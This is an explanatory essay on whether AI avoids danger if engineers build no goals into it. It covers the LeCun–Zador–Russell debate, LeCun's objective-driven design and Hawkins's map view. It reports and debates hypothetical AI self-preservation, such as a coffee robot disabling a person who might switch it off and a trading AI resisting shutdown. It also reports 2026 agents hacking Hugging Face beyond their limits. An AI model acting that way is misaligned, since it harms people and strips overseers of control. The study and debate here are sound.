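# "Just don't build goals into it": the reply to AI risk and whether it works

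## What the reply claims and how to test it

Some researchers warn that AI systems more capable than people might escape human control and, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. A common reply is that AI is a tool and engineers choose what it works towards, so it will not endanger us through its own aims unless they build such aims into it. This report calls this the no-goals reply.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, so "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it." In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes a blunter version from the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason to think that even a superintelligent machine would do anything but "sit there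 waiting for some input from us."

The no-goals reply answers a worry about AI's motives more than its ability. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces the fear to the idea of a machine that wants something, rather than one that knows a great deal. People who give the reply can still think AI is dangerous in other ways, including in the hands of bad or careless people. LeCun and Zador expect AI to be turned into weapons and to disrupt the job market, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

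People still make this reply now that AI can do much more. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun told Forlini that the incident did not worry him. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed badly designed "sandboxes," the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

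### Three claims in similar words

People who say "just don't build goals into it" can mean at least three different things.

The most modest claim is that AI will have no animal drives, meaning standing motives such as hunger, self-preservation or dominance that evolution gave animals. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) explains why AI might lack them. Natural selection works on whole organisms, and those that don't survive to reproduce pass nothing on. Training works on a model's internal settings and keeps whatever improves performance on the tasks, and the system's own survival isn't part of the score. Drexler allows that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, but he denies that a will to survive underlies and organizes their behavior by default.

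Others go further and say that a highly intelligent machine doesn't need goals at all. According to Summify's summary of a conversation with Jeff Hawkins, who studies the neocortex, he compares such a machine to a map, which people can use for many purposes but which has no purpose of its own. Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI," which computes and displays options and leaves any action to people, is a similar idea, as is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's plan for a pure predictor.

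Another claim is that AI will have goals, but only the ones we choose, with safeguards attached. This is LeCun's engineering proposal, and it conflicts with the map. In a February 2026 post, which the blog essay *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, he rejects Bengio's plan outright: "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agrees with Bengio that today's language models are unsafe, but he thinks the problem is that they have no objectives and merely emulate the humans who wrote their training text. He wants systems that, by construction, can only fulfil the goals we give them within the limits we set.

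The differences matter because an objection to one claim may not apply to the others. Evidence that engineers often write down the wrong objective would count against LeCun's design, but not against the comparison of a predictor to a map. Evidence that a predictor had picked up goals during training would undermine that comparison, but the claim about animal drives could still be true.

### Objectives, goals and drives in a route planner

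The vocabulary is slippery, so it helps to pin it to something familiar. Take the route planner on a phone.

Its engineers write an objective, a quantity for the system to make as small or as large as possible, which here is travel time. If the segments of a route take t₁, t₂, … , tₙ minutes, the objective is the sum of those times, and the planner looks for the route with the smallest sum. LeCun describes the same two parts in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), with one component that checks how good a proposed answer is and another that searches for the best one. Suppose the motorway takes 34 minutes and the coast road takes 41. The planner picks the motorway. If the engineers then add a penalty of ten minutes per toll, and the motorway has one toll, its score rises to 44 and the planner picks the coast road. The engineers changed the planner's behaviour by changing one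 line, and this is what many people have in mind when they say that we choose what AI works towards.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) similarly treats the simplest goals as desirable states of the world into which an agent steers its environment. The planner on the phone only draws a line on a screen, which the driver can ignore. When the same calculation controls the steering, brakes and motor, the car will find another way to the station if a lorry blocks the high street. Arriving at the station is now a goal of the car, and the car is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about outcomes.

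A system's goal can differ from its written objective. If engineers trained the car on recorded trips to the station that all happened to end at the taxi rank outside, the car might learn to head for taxi ranks. If somebody then moved the rank, the car would drive to the new location, even though its written objective was still to reach the station.

Agency also comes in degrees. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts a thermostat near the bottom of the scale, a chess engine higher up, and a human, who can revise goals and pursue them for decades, higher still. He suggests testing a system by rewiring it. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will cool a room that it should warm. An agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need some model of what causes what.

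None of this requires consciousness. Some researchers doubt that goals are objective properties of a system at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a high score means only that a particular formal model fits the system well. This is a reason for caution about borderline cases, but it matters less in clear ones, such as the car that keeps arriving at the station.

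The car has goals but, so far, no drives, and it does nothing when parked without a destination. Boudry thinks the whole debate suffers because people use "goal" both for the deep, context-independent motives of evolved creatures and for the narrow targets that people program into machines.

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A self-driving car with a low battery stops to charge, though nobody told it to value electricity. By the same logic, the car would have a reason to avoid being switched off halfway, since it would then not arrive. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will work out that it must survive to do what we asked. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputed this in the same essay, on the grounds that a person sent to fetch coffee does not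 start hoarding the world's resources. Whoever is right, an AI could in principle try to preserve itself either because it has a drive to survive or because surviving helps it achieve another goal. Showing that AI lacks the drive rules out only the first possibility.

### How engineers make a current model

Programmers write a conventional route planner's instructions by hand, but they don't write language models that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes a process for developing them in stages.

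Engineers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. They feed it enormous amounts of text, and at each point the network produces a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every "token," which may be part of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Levine writes the objective as the average of −log s(x), where s(x) is the probability that the network gave to the text x, and calls this quantity surprise. A word given a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.69, and a word given a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. The average never reaches zero, because human writing is not perfectly predictable. After weeks or months of training on tens of thousands of chips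 or more, engineers have a "base model," which is good at continuing text.

The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two sources for the score. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgments, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With verifiable rewards, the score comes from checking the result, such as whether a program passed its tests or the answer to a maths problem is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules for accuracy and format to train its R1 model in elaborate step-by-step reasoning, without any human preference data. Developers now rely mainly on such checks to build reasoning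 models and agents.

Finally, developers connect the model to other software. This code, called "scaffolding," gives the model memory, a web browser, a computer to operate and a way to carry out plans over many steps. A user types what they want in ordinary language, and the system starts working on the task. This step turns a text predictor into an agent, and it corresponds to connecting the planner to the steering wheel.

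People write objectives at several points. Engineers write the prediction objective in the first stage and the rules that check answers in the second, and the user writes a request at the end. For the reward model, people supply the comparisons, but the training algorithm produces the scoring function from them, so no engineer writes down the quantity that the language model is then trained to maximize.

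Nobody writes a model's weights or the methods they encode. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the models "aren't programmed directly by humans" but learn their own strategies, which their developers mostly cannot read. In one experiment, the company's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it." They expected the model to choose words one at a time until it needed a rhyme, but they found the concept "rabbit" active before it began the second line. When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. No engineer had programmed it to plan rhymes. Planning a rhyme is a long way from planning a takeover, but it is a clear case of a model aiming at a later word even though it produces only one word at a time.

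Even the request at the end may not come from a person. According to Levine, hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face incident adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, and no human had supplied that goal. LeCun may well be right that the agents did what they were asked, but it is less clear that "we" asked them.

### Four questions

Whether the reply works depends on four questions, and they bear on the three claims unequally.

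The first question is whether the objective engineers write is the one they intend. Levine gives the example of a content recommender meant to benefit users. Its makers don't define "benefit" and measure success by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well, even if the system has no hidden motive. This question matters most for anyone who, like LeCun, relies on chosen goals and written safeguards.

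The map claim and the chosen-goals claim both depend on whether training with the right objective produces only goals that match it. Rewarding a behaviour does not directly make a system want the reward, and Levine notes that agents often end up pursuing something other than what their training rewarded, especially when conditions change after training. Drexler draws a more reassuring conclusion from this gap between rewards and goals, which is that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. But he also points out that language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them.

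The third question, which assumes the engineers got even more right, is whether a harmless goal that was correctly specified and faithfully learned could still lead to harmful subgoals. Hinton and Mitchell disagree about this. Drexler adds a condition that people often omit, which is that the argument for such subgoals applies to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about goals. The argument could therefore apply to a self-driving car but not to a planner that only displays routes.

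That defence depends on people's willingness to stop at the display, so the fourth question is whether they will refrain from building agents. The answer depends on companies, customers and governments as much as on machines. Drexler says that his side need only show that some designs keep highly capable systems steerable. That would establish that a safe option exists, but people would still have to choose it, and Levine describes a competitive pressure against doing so, because those who hand work over to AI outcompete those who do not. Agents are also improving quickly. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person about sixteen hours, up from seconds in 2019.

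## Intelligence without a survival instinct: LeCun and Zador against Russell

On September 26, 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* by LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. They argue that intelligence is therefore only a means, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which wired the drives to survive and reproduce into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so a machine could be brilliant without caring whether it survives or who is in charge.

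LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't give it the urge to dominate. They think people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because we descend from violent primates, among whom cleverness helped individuals rise in the group and leave more offspring.

Evidence from other intelligent animals suggests that the link between intelligence and the drive to dominate is an accident of our ancestry. LeCun and Zador write in Scientific American that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over access to them. If intelligence produced a drive to dominate, females should show it as much as males,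 since they are presumably about as intelligent. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence.

The animal comparison is reasonable evidence about dominance, but not about the survival instinct. A female elephant with no interest in ruling other elephants will still run from a tiger. Every animal in the comparison evolved by natural selection and tries to stay alive, so none of them is an example of intelligence without a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador have only their evolutionary argument to support the claim that such intelligence is possible.

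Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, pointed out a gap in that argument: even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else can. LeCun and Zador are best read as saying that natural selection is the only process we know has produced a survival instinct, so the burden is on anyone who expects a machine to try to survive to name another. Turner thought they had at least one good point, that since we choose the AI's objective, why must it reward seeking power?

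The best-known answer is that an AI could acquire instrumental goals, such as staying switched on to finish a task. The article doesn't discuss them. It does cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Somebody would have to write that law into the robot, and LeCun soon came to rely on rules of this kind.

### Boudry's version in 2026

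Boudry makes the same case in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, from March 2026, in answer to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that the AI race already exposes AI systems to natural selection. Boudry thinks AI development is more like the domestication of animals, since people decide which systems get to "reproduce" and choose the friendly and obedient ones. This premise is better than the one from 2019 because Boudry allows for selection and asks who does the selecting. But breeders also get traits they don't want, and Boudry himself mentions that ChatGPT and other language models came out obsequious.

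He also addresses instrumental goals, which LeCun and Zador had left out. In the full essay, available at HumanProgress, he observes that no chess program resists being switched off just as it is about to deliver mate, even though it can't checkmate anyone while unplugged. This tells us little about a system whose model of the world includes its own off switch, because a chess program's model contains a board and pieces but no off switch.

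Boudry also answers that designers should make goals conditional and limited in time. A system should pursue its task only while it is running, and always subject to further instructions. He suggests adding a clause that cuts the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming. These are sensible requirements, but engineers must write them correctly and instil them through training. Boudry thus moves from claiming that AI won't have animal drives to claiming that we can choose its goals well. LeCun had made the same shift within days of publishing the article.

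### LeCun's five replies

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where it started an argument in the comments. Ben Pace preserved the exchange in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). A commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from making more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added a toy model in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee disables a person who might switch it off. Neither machine has a survival instinct. Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five responses.

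He began by saying that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and you can then turn it off. This is true of errands, but he concedes that the robot has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives. His reply also doesn't cover Olds's trader, whose task never ends.

LeCun's second reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. His third was that one would have to be rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms later, when the machine misbehaves in a way nobody foresaw. He compared adding these terms to the way education and laws add to the motives that evolution gave us.

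LeCun's last two replies assume that the safeguards have failed. His fourth was that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, whose size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This argument applies best to a single robot in a known place, and less well to software that can copy itself to other computers. His fifth was that a machine designed solely to neutralize the rogue one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

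None of the five says that AI, having never evolved, will lack a reason to preserve itself. LeCun was now arguing instead that engineers will choose objectives with safeguards and correct them when they go wrong. The two positions are compatible, but they need different evidence, since facts about elephants don't show whether engineers will write good safeguards.

LeCun thought this was hardly in doubt. He wrote that Russell's warning was a bit like saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but saw no reason why we would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot that could kill people without giving it priorities that ruled this out.

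The comparison has two problems. Unlike a car with its brakes, the robot in Russell's model has a reason to disable its off switch. People also sometimes build bad brakes, and LeCun himself expected mistakes, mentioning that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. In October 2026 he told Forlini that the recent incidents with rogue AI agents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. If he is right, some leading AI companies have already failed to build adequate safeguards. Perhaps better engineers would have included them, but LeCun argued in 2019 that nobody would be stupid enough to leave them out.

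LeCun also returned to the article's example of orangutans. He argued that instrumental goals must drive behaviour much less strongly than hardwired objectives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. Here the article's evidence does bear on Russell's argument, but Russell didn't respond. He could have said that a solitary ape gains little by dominating other apes, so its lack of interest in doing so doesn't show that instrumental goals are weak.

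### Is killing ever the best plan?

Zador also questioned whether getting rid of the human is the best plan in Russell's example. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful takes a great risk by killing people, because they may retaliate or may have built protector robots that are at least as well armed. An all-powerful robot has endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador thought killing all humans would almost never be the best option.

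Russell answered that it was the best option in the model he had defined. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. Zador replied that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could say 642 and −638, but that this isn't a natural answer.

I think each of them was right about something, but they were answering different questions.

Russell's model proves that a harmless objective can make harming someone the best plan, but not that this happens often. Zador's force field avoids the killing but still leaves people without control of the robot. Turner concluded that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the real world and the objectives an AI might plausibly have.

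Russell's larger complaint was about the way people build AI, which is to specify a fixed objective for the machine to pursue. He calls this the "standard model" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes his alternative, a machine that has to pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. So Russell wasn't defending AI without goals either. He and LeCun both expected the first version of an objective to be wrong, but LeCun relied on engineers to correct it, while Russell wanted the machine to allow for the error.

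LeCun went further and wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but in his telling they pursued profit and outwitted everyone else for decades. LeCun regarded the behaviour of companies as a problem of law and economics rather than AI. He may be right, but that doesn't show that a threat has to be deliberate. Each man also cited Facebook's decision to change what its ranking system maximized as evidence for his own side.

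### Where Bengio thought they parted

Bengio tried to summarize the argument while it was still going on. LeCun and Zador say we would be stupid to give AI an instinct for dominance. Russell says AI can be dangerous without one, because dangerous behaviour can arise from subgoals and from objectives that don't quite match our values. LeCun and Zador reply that we would be stupid not to program in laws that protect people. Russell doubts that anyone can make the match exact, and fears that a powerful AI would exploit any remaining gap.

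Bengio suspected that the rest of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability that we can fix the problem, and Russell was not. The figure was only an illustration, but if the other 0.1% meant the death of all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight million deaths.

Zador agreed with much of the summary, including that aligning AI with human values is an unsolved problem. LeCun thought everyone could accept that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought the remaining disagreement was over the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable."

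The word "somehow" suggests a misunderstanding of Russell's point. His robot protects its off switch because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. It might not fetch coffee with a new objective either, so it would have the same reason to stop people from editing the old one. LeCun had a good argument that machines should be easier to control than people, because parents and courts can shape a person only from outside, whereas engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio accepted this, but the argument assumes that the machine lets engineers make the change.

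Bengio also worried that, while mistakes in human objectives used to do limited, local damage, more powerful agents can do more harm before anyone reacts. LeCun's answer in 2026 is that there will be time to react. Park Ji-eun (2026), of the Korean outlet iNews24, reports him telling an audience in Seoul that AI advances gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity.

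Russell never explained why defensive AI wouldn't work, though he called Zador's ideas "frankly terrifying" and joked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio guessed that Russell's objection was that the defensive systems would carry weapons and might have bad objectives themselves. LeCun replied that the defensive systems would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

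Suppose that a powerful AI has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a second system guarding it has a 1% chance of failing to stop it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both happening is 1 in 10,000. But if engineers build both systems by the same methods, the same mistake could affect both, and the chance could be much closer to 1%.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun was also unworried in 2019 because essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then did its task without using that objective, so it couldn't spontaneously change its behaviour. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels." The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quoted Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who similarly compared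 such worries to people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents.

Companies now sell AI agents, so this reason no longer holds. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that almost none of these agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous.

His alternative is "objective-driven AI," which he set out in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An "actor" proposes a sequence of actions, and a "world model" predicts their results. A cost module scores those results, with lower scores being better. A "configurator" sets up the other five parts for the task.

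The world model M predicts each new state from the previous state and action, so that sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ). The actor searches for the actions that minimize the total cost, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ). The system carries out the first action, observes the world again and makes a new plan.

Guardrails go into the same calculation, like the toll penalty in the route planner. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives some of LeCun's examples from 2025, including obeying humans, empathy, and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a kitchen robot can put a knife away in 4 seconds by swinging its arm past the cook, or in 9 seconds by waiting for her to move. If a guardrail adds 100 for swinging a knife near a person, the first plan's total is 104 and the second's is still 9, so the robot waits.

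A big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty of this kind. If the penalty for waiting were 200, the robot would swing its arm anyway. Engineers could instead forbid the plan outright, but either version works only if the robot detects the cook and correctly predicts where its arm will go.

The design does have an advantage over today's language models. LeCun (2024), the slides for a talk at Harvard, lists being safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" among the requirements for advanced machine intelligence. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's behaviour on examples, and as LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika, there are always more prompts than anyone can train for. An objective-driven system would check each plan, including those nobody had thought of during training, against its guardrails before acting.

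But LeCun's system would still have goals. It would consult its objective at every step and search for new ways to achieve it, which he had said the systems of 2019 couldn't do. It would also have drives. Meta AI quotes him as saying that the cost module is where "basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside," and the module counts damage to the agent as a cost. In TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he calls hardwired objectives and guardrails the AI equivalent of instincts. The 2019 article said that AI has no survival instinct because it never evolved one, but three years later LeCun was proposing that engineers build in something like one.

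Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, examines the proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He quotes LeCun's 2022 paper as suggesting built-in equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity. Byrnes argues that a robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Engineers could leave out hunger, but he thinks that a capable system may need curiosity and that many useful goals would cause the same problem.

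The paper also says that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the hardwired part of the cost, so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's promise in 2019 that engineers would correct objectives as problems emerged, because locking the cost protects bad guardrails as well as good ones. Perhaps he means that engineers would fix mistakes in the next version, or in the separate, trainable part of the cost module.

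The system's behavior then depends on what engineers put into the cost module, which the paper describes in only a few phrases, such as making the system feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes imagines people labeling video frames for joy, praise and pain, and a neural network learning to score new scenes the same way. A room full of people on heroin, thanking the machine for supplying the drug, might then score very well. Byrnes admits that he is guessing at the method and that LeCun may have had something better in mind.

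## The neocortex as a map without motives: Hawkins and Byrnes

LeCun and Zador argued from evolution that an intelligent machine needn't have drives. Jeff Hawkins goes further, arguing from the anatomy of the brain that intelligence needs no goals at all. Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and in 2005 he founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of a mammal's brain. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex does almost everything we call intelligence, while our wants come from other parts of the brain. If he is right, every human brain contains an intelligent system with no motives of its own, and engineers could copy that part and leave out the rest.

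### A model of the world with no destination

Hawkins starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the circuits of the neocortex look much the same in the regions for vision, touch and language. Mountcastle therefore proposed that these regions all run the same basic algorithm. In the 2025 Jim Rutt Show episode *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins says the neocortex has about 150,000 repeated units, called "cortical columns," each roughly the size of a small grain of rice.

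A column that serves a fingertip receives input only from that patch of skin. As the finger moves over a coffee cup, the column links each sensation to a location on the cup and so learns the cup's shape. Columns for other fingers and the eyes learn their own models of the same cup, and together they identify the object by a process Hawkins compares to voting. He thinks we learn abstract subjects such as mathematics and history in the same way, though he told Rutt he has only part of the explanation.

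In *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He compared it to an architect's model of a house, which shows how far the garage is from the swimming pool before anyone builds either. The brain's model also covers how things behave, so a person can imagine the results of an action before taking it. Hawkins's "map" therefore contains much more than a street map does, but it doesn't include goals.

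In Hawkins's account, the destinations come from the "old brain," his term for everything outside the neocortex. He illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which the old brain is hungry. The neocortex calmly reports two places that had food in the past, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The mention of tigers makes the old brain release chemicals that amount to an order not to cross the field. Hawkins adds that an aggressive person and a kind one would use the same map differently because their older brain areas differ.

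### Why Hawkins isn't worried

Hawkins concludes that a machine that copies only the neocortex would have no more ambition than a map. He accepts that people could add motives, but says we "have to go out of our way to design in motivations."

He also considers what would happen if they did. People like Russell worry about a machine that pursues a harmful goal and can't be stopped. Hawkins thinks this depends on two unlikely things. The machine would have to accept our first request and then ignore all later ones, and he asks why anyone would design it like that. It would also have to commandeer enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it, which he thinks would require controlling most of the world's communications, production and transport. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could use blackmail instead, but we already guard against people who might do the same, for example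 by requiring more than one person to launch a missile.

Finally, Hawkins expects engineers to build in safety features. His car normally responds to the pedals, but it overrides him and brakes if it detects an obstacle ahead. He says you could describe this as obeying Asimov's laws of robotics or simply as good engineering.

Of Hawkins's arguments, only the comparison with a map is about a machine without goals. His arguments about improbabilities and brakes concern a machine that already has goals, and for that machine he relies, as LeCun does, on engineers to choose the goals well and keep control.

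### What he and his colleagues have said since

Hawkins still held this view in 2025, when he told The Jim Rutt Show that the neocortex has no desires or goals by itself, although it will work out how to achieve a goal you give it. He sees no risk in the modelling system itself, only in what people do with it, and he thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is badly wrong on this point. His team doesn't copy the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and aggression, and doesn't want to.

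By then he had set up the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that turns his theory into software. Its director, Viviane Clay, takes the same view. In the forum thread *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a user called markellingsen worried that the project's AI might turn out amoral. Clay replied that this was like "asking whether a map has ethics," and that what people do with the models is up to them.

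Clay takes safety seriously, but the dangers she discusses come from people. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, she argues that nobody can keep a powerful technology away from everyone who would misuse it, so it is safer to publish the code and let others find the flaws and develop defences. This may be right about misuse, but publishing the code also means that anyone who downloads it could add motives, even if doing so takes deliberate effort.

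The project's technical work fits the map comparison less well. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025, revised August 2026), Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay write that every column, as far as anyone knows, has an output related to movement. Even columns in visual areas send signals to a region that moves the eyes. When a column generates a movement, they write, "it is to achieve a goal relative to its models." *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a paper about the project's first system, Monty, describes modules that propose states to bring about and then output actions.

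Unlike a road map, Monty acts to get information, moving a sensor over a cup until it recognizes the cup. Like the self-driving car on its way to the station, it has a goal, though a very modest one. Hawkins can fairly answer that this goal serves the modelling and that any larger goal would have to come from outside. Monty would then have no drives, but that is a weaker claim than saying that intelligence involves no goals.

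### Is there an old brain to leave out?

Steven Byrnes, whose criticism of LeCun's design appeared above, also reviewed Hawkins's book. He accepts much of its neuroscience but predicted that its talk of old and new brains would drive neuroscientists nuts.

One complaint is that the neocortex isn't especially new. It is closely related to the pallium, a structure that birds and reptiles also have, and the neuroscientist Paul Cisek traces the pallium back to the earliest proto-brains. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared birds with primates and found no obvious difference in intelligence once she allowed for the number of neurons. The supposedly old cerebellum and thalamus also expanded massively along with the neocortex in human evolution.

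Hawkins can concede all this, because his argument depends on what each part of the brain does, not on how old it is. A more serious question is whether the neocortex can do its work without the other parts.

The neocortex depends on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which nearly all sensory information reaches it. Hawkins and colleagues now assign part of the computing to the thalamus too. If you tilt your head by 20 degrees while reading, the text falls on the retina at an angle, but you can still read it easily. They propose that cells in the thalamus correct the angle before the signal reaches the neocortex. This makes the division between the neocortex and older brain structures less clear, but it doesn't weaken the claim about motives, because rotating an image doesn't require any.

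The basal ganglia are a bigger problem. These structures help select actions, and Byrnes thinks they also store what a person has learned to want. On his account, when someone wants to get out of debt, the neocortex holds the knowledge of what debt is, while the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, holds the fact that getting out of it would be good. A reader with graduate training in neuroscience told him that the striatum filters thoughts as well as movements, through thousands of loops that run from the neocortex to the older areas and back. That reader could not accept that anyone could safely separate the neocortex from those areas. Hawkins and colleagues call the neocortex's connections to the striatum "undoubtedly important" but leave them outside the scope of their paper, so the latest version of the theory doesn't answer this objection.

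The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose brain injuries had drastically reduced their emotions. Their intellect was largely intact, which is some evidence for Hawkins's view that thinking and wanting are separable. But they made disastrous decisions and often couldn't decide at all. A machine with nothing resembling emotion might likewise understand its options but be unable to choose among them.

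Like Hawkins, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, but he puts the boundary in a different place. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's version in Asterisk. A "learning subsystem," made up mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. A "steering subsystem," mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved instincts and sends the learning subsystem signals that mark things as good or bad.

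Marblestone cites a 2023 *Nature* study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. You would expect this if many specialized instincts evolved there and the neocortex learns everything else. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Marblestone finds the theory promising but says its details are far from validated.

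The most important difference for AI is that Hawkins groups the striatum with the old brain, which engineers could leave out, while Byrnes groups it with the learning subsystem. A machine that copied Byrnes's learning subsystem would therefore include a place for storing what is worth pursuing, but the original signals of good and bad would still have to come from somewhere else.

### Somebody has to judge the plans

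Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that intelligence and motivation are separable. His reply starts from the robots Hawkins wants to build. Hawkins hopes that intelligent robots will construct a habitat for people on Mars, and remarks that we wouldn't want to find them lying around in the sunlight all day. He told Rutt that if such a robot had to repair a tool and had no screwdriver, it might look for something similar and try a nail clipper. A robot with only a map would have no reason to repair the tool.

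So the Mars robots need motives, and Byrnes asks how engineers would supply them. He takes his design from the conversation about tigers. An artificial neocortex proposes plans, and a separate component, which he calls the judge, approves or rejects them.

The judge can't be too clever. If it understood the world as well as the neocortex does, it would need motives of its own, and the engineers would face the same problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes that it is a fairly simple program written by people. One reader suggested using a complicated neural network instead, which wouldn't need motives because it would be trained only to recognize patterns. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know how anyone would train it. He wondered whether engineers would show it 5,000 examples of a robot accepting correction and 5,000 of a robot resisting it.

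A simple judge has to rate ideas that it doesn't understand. Suppose the robot needs an oxygen machine for the colony, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs lubricant, and there isn't any. The neocortex thinks of substitutes, some promising and some useless, and the judge has to rate them without knowing what a lubricant is.

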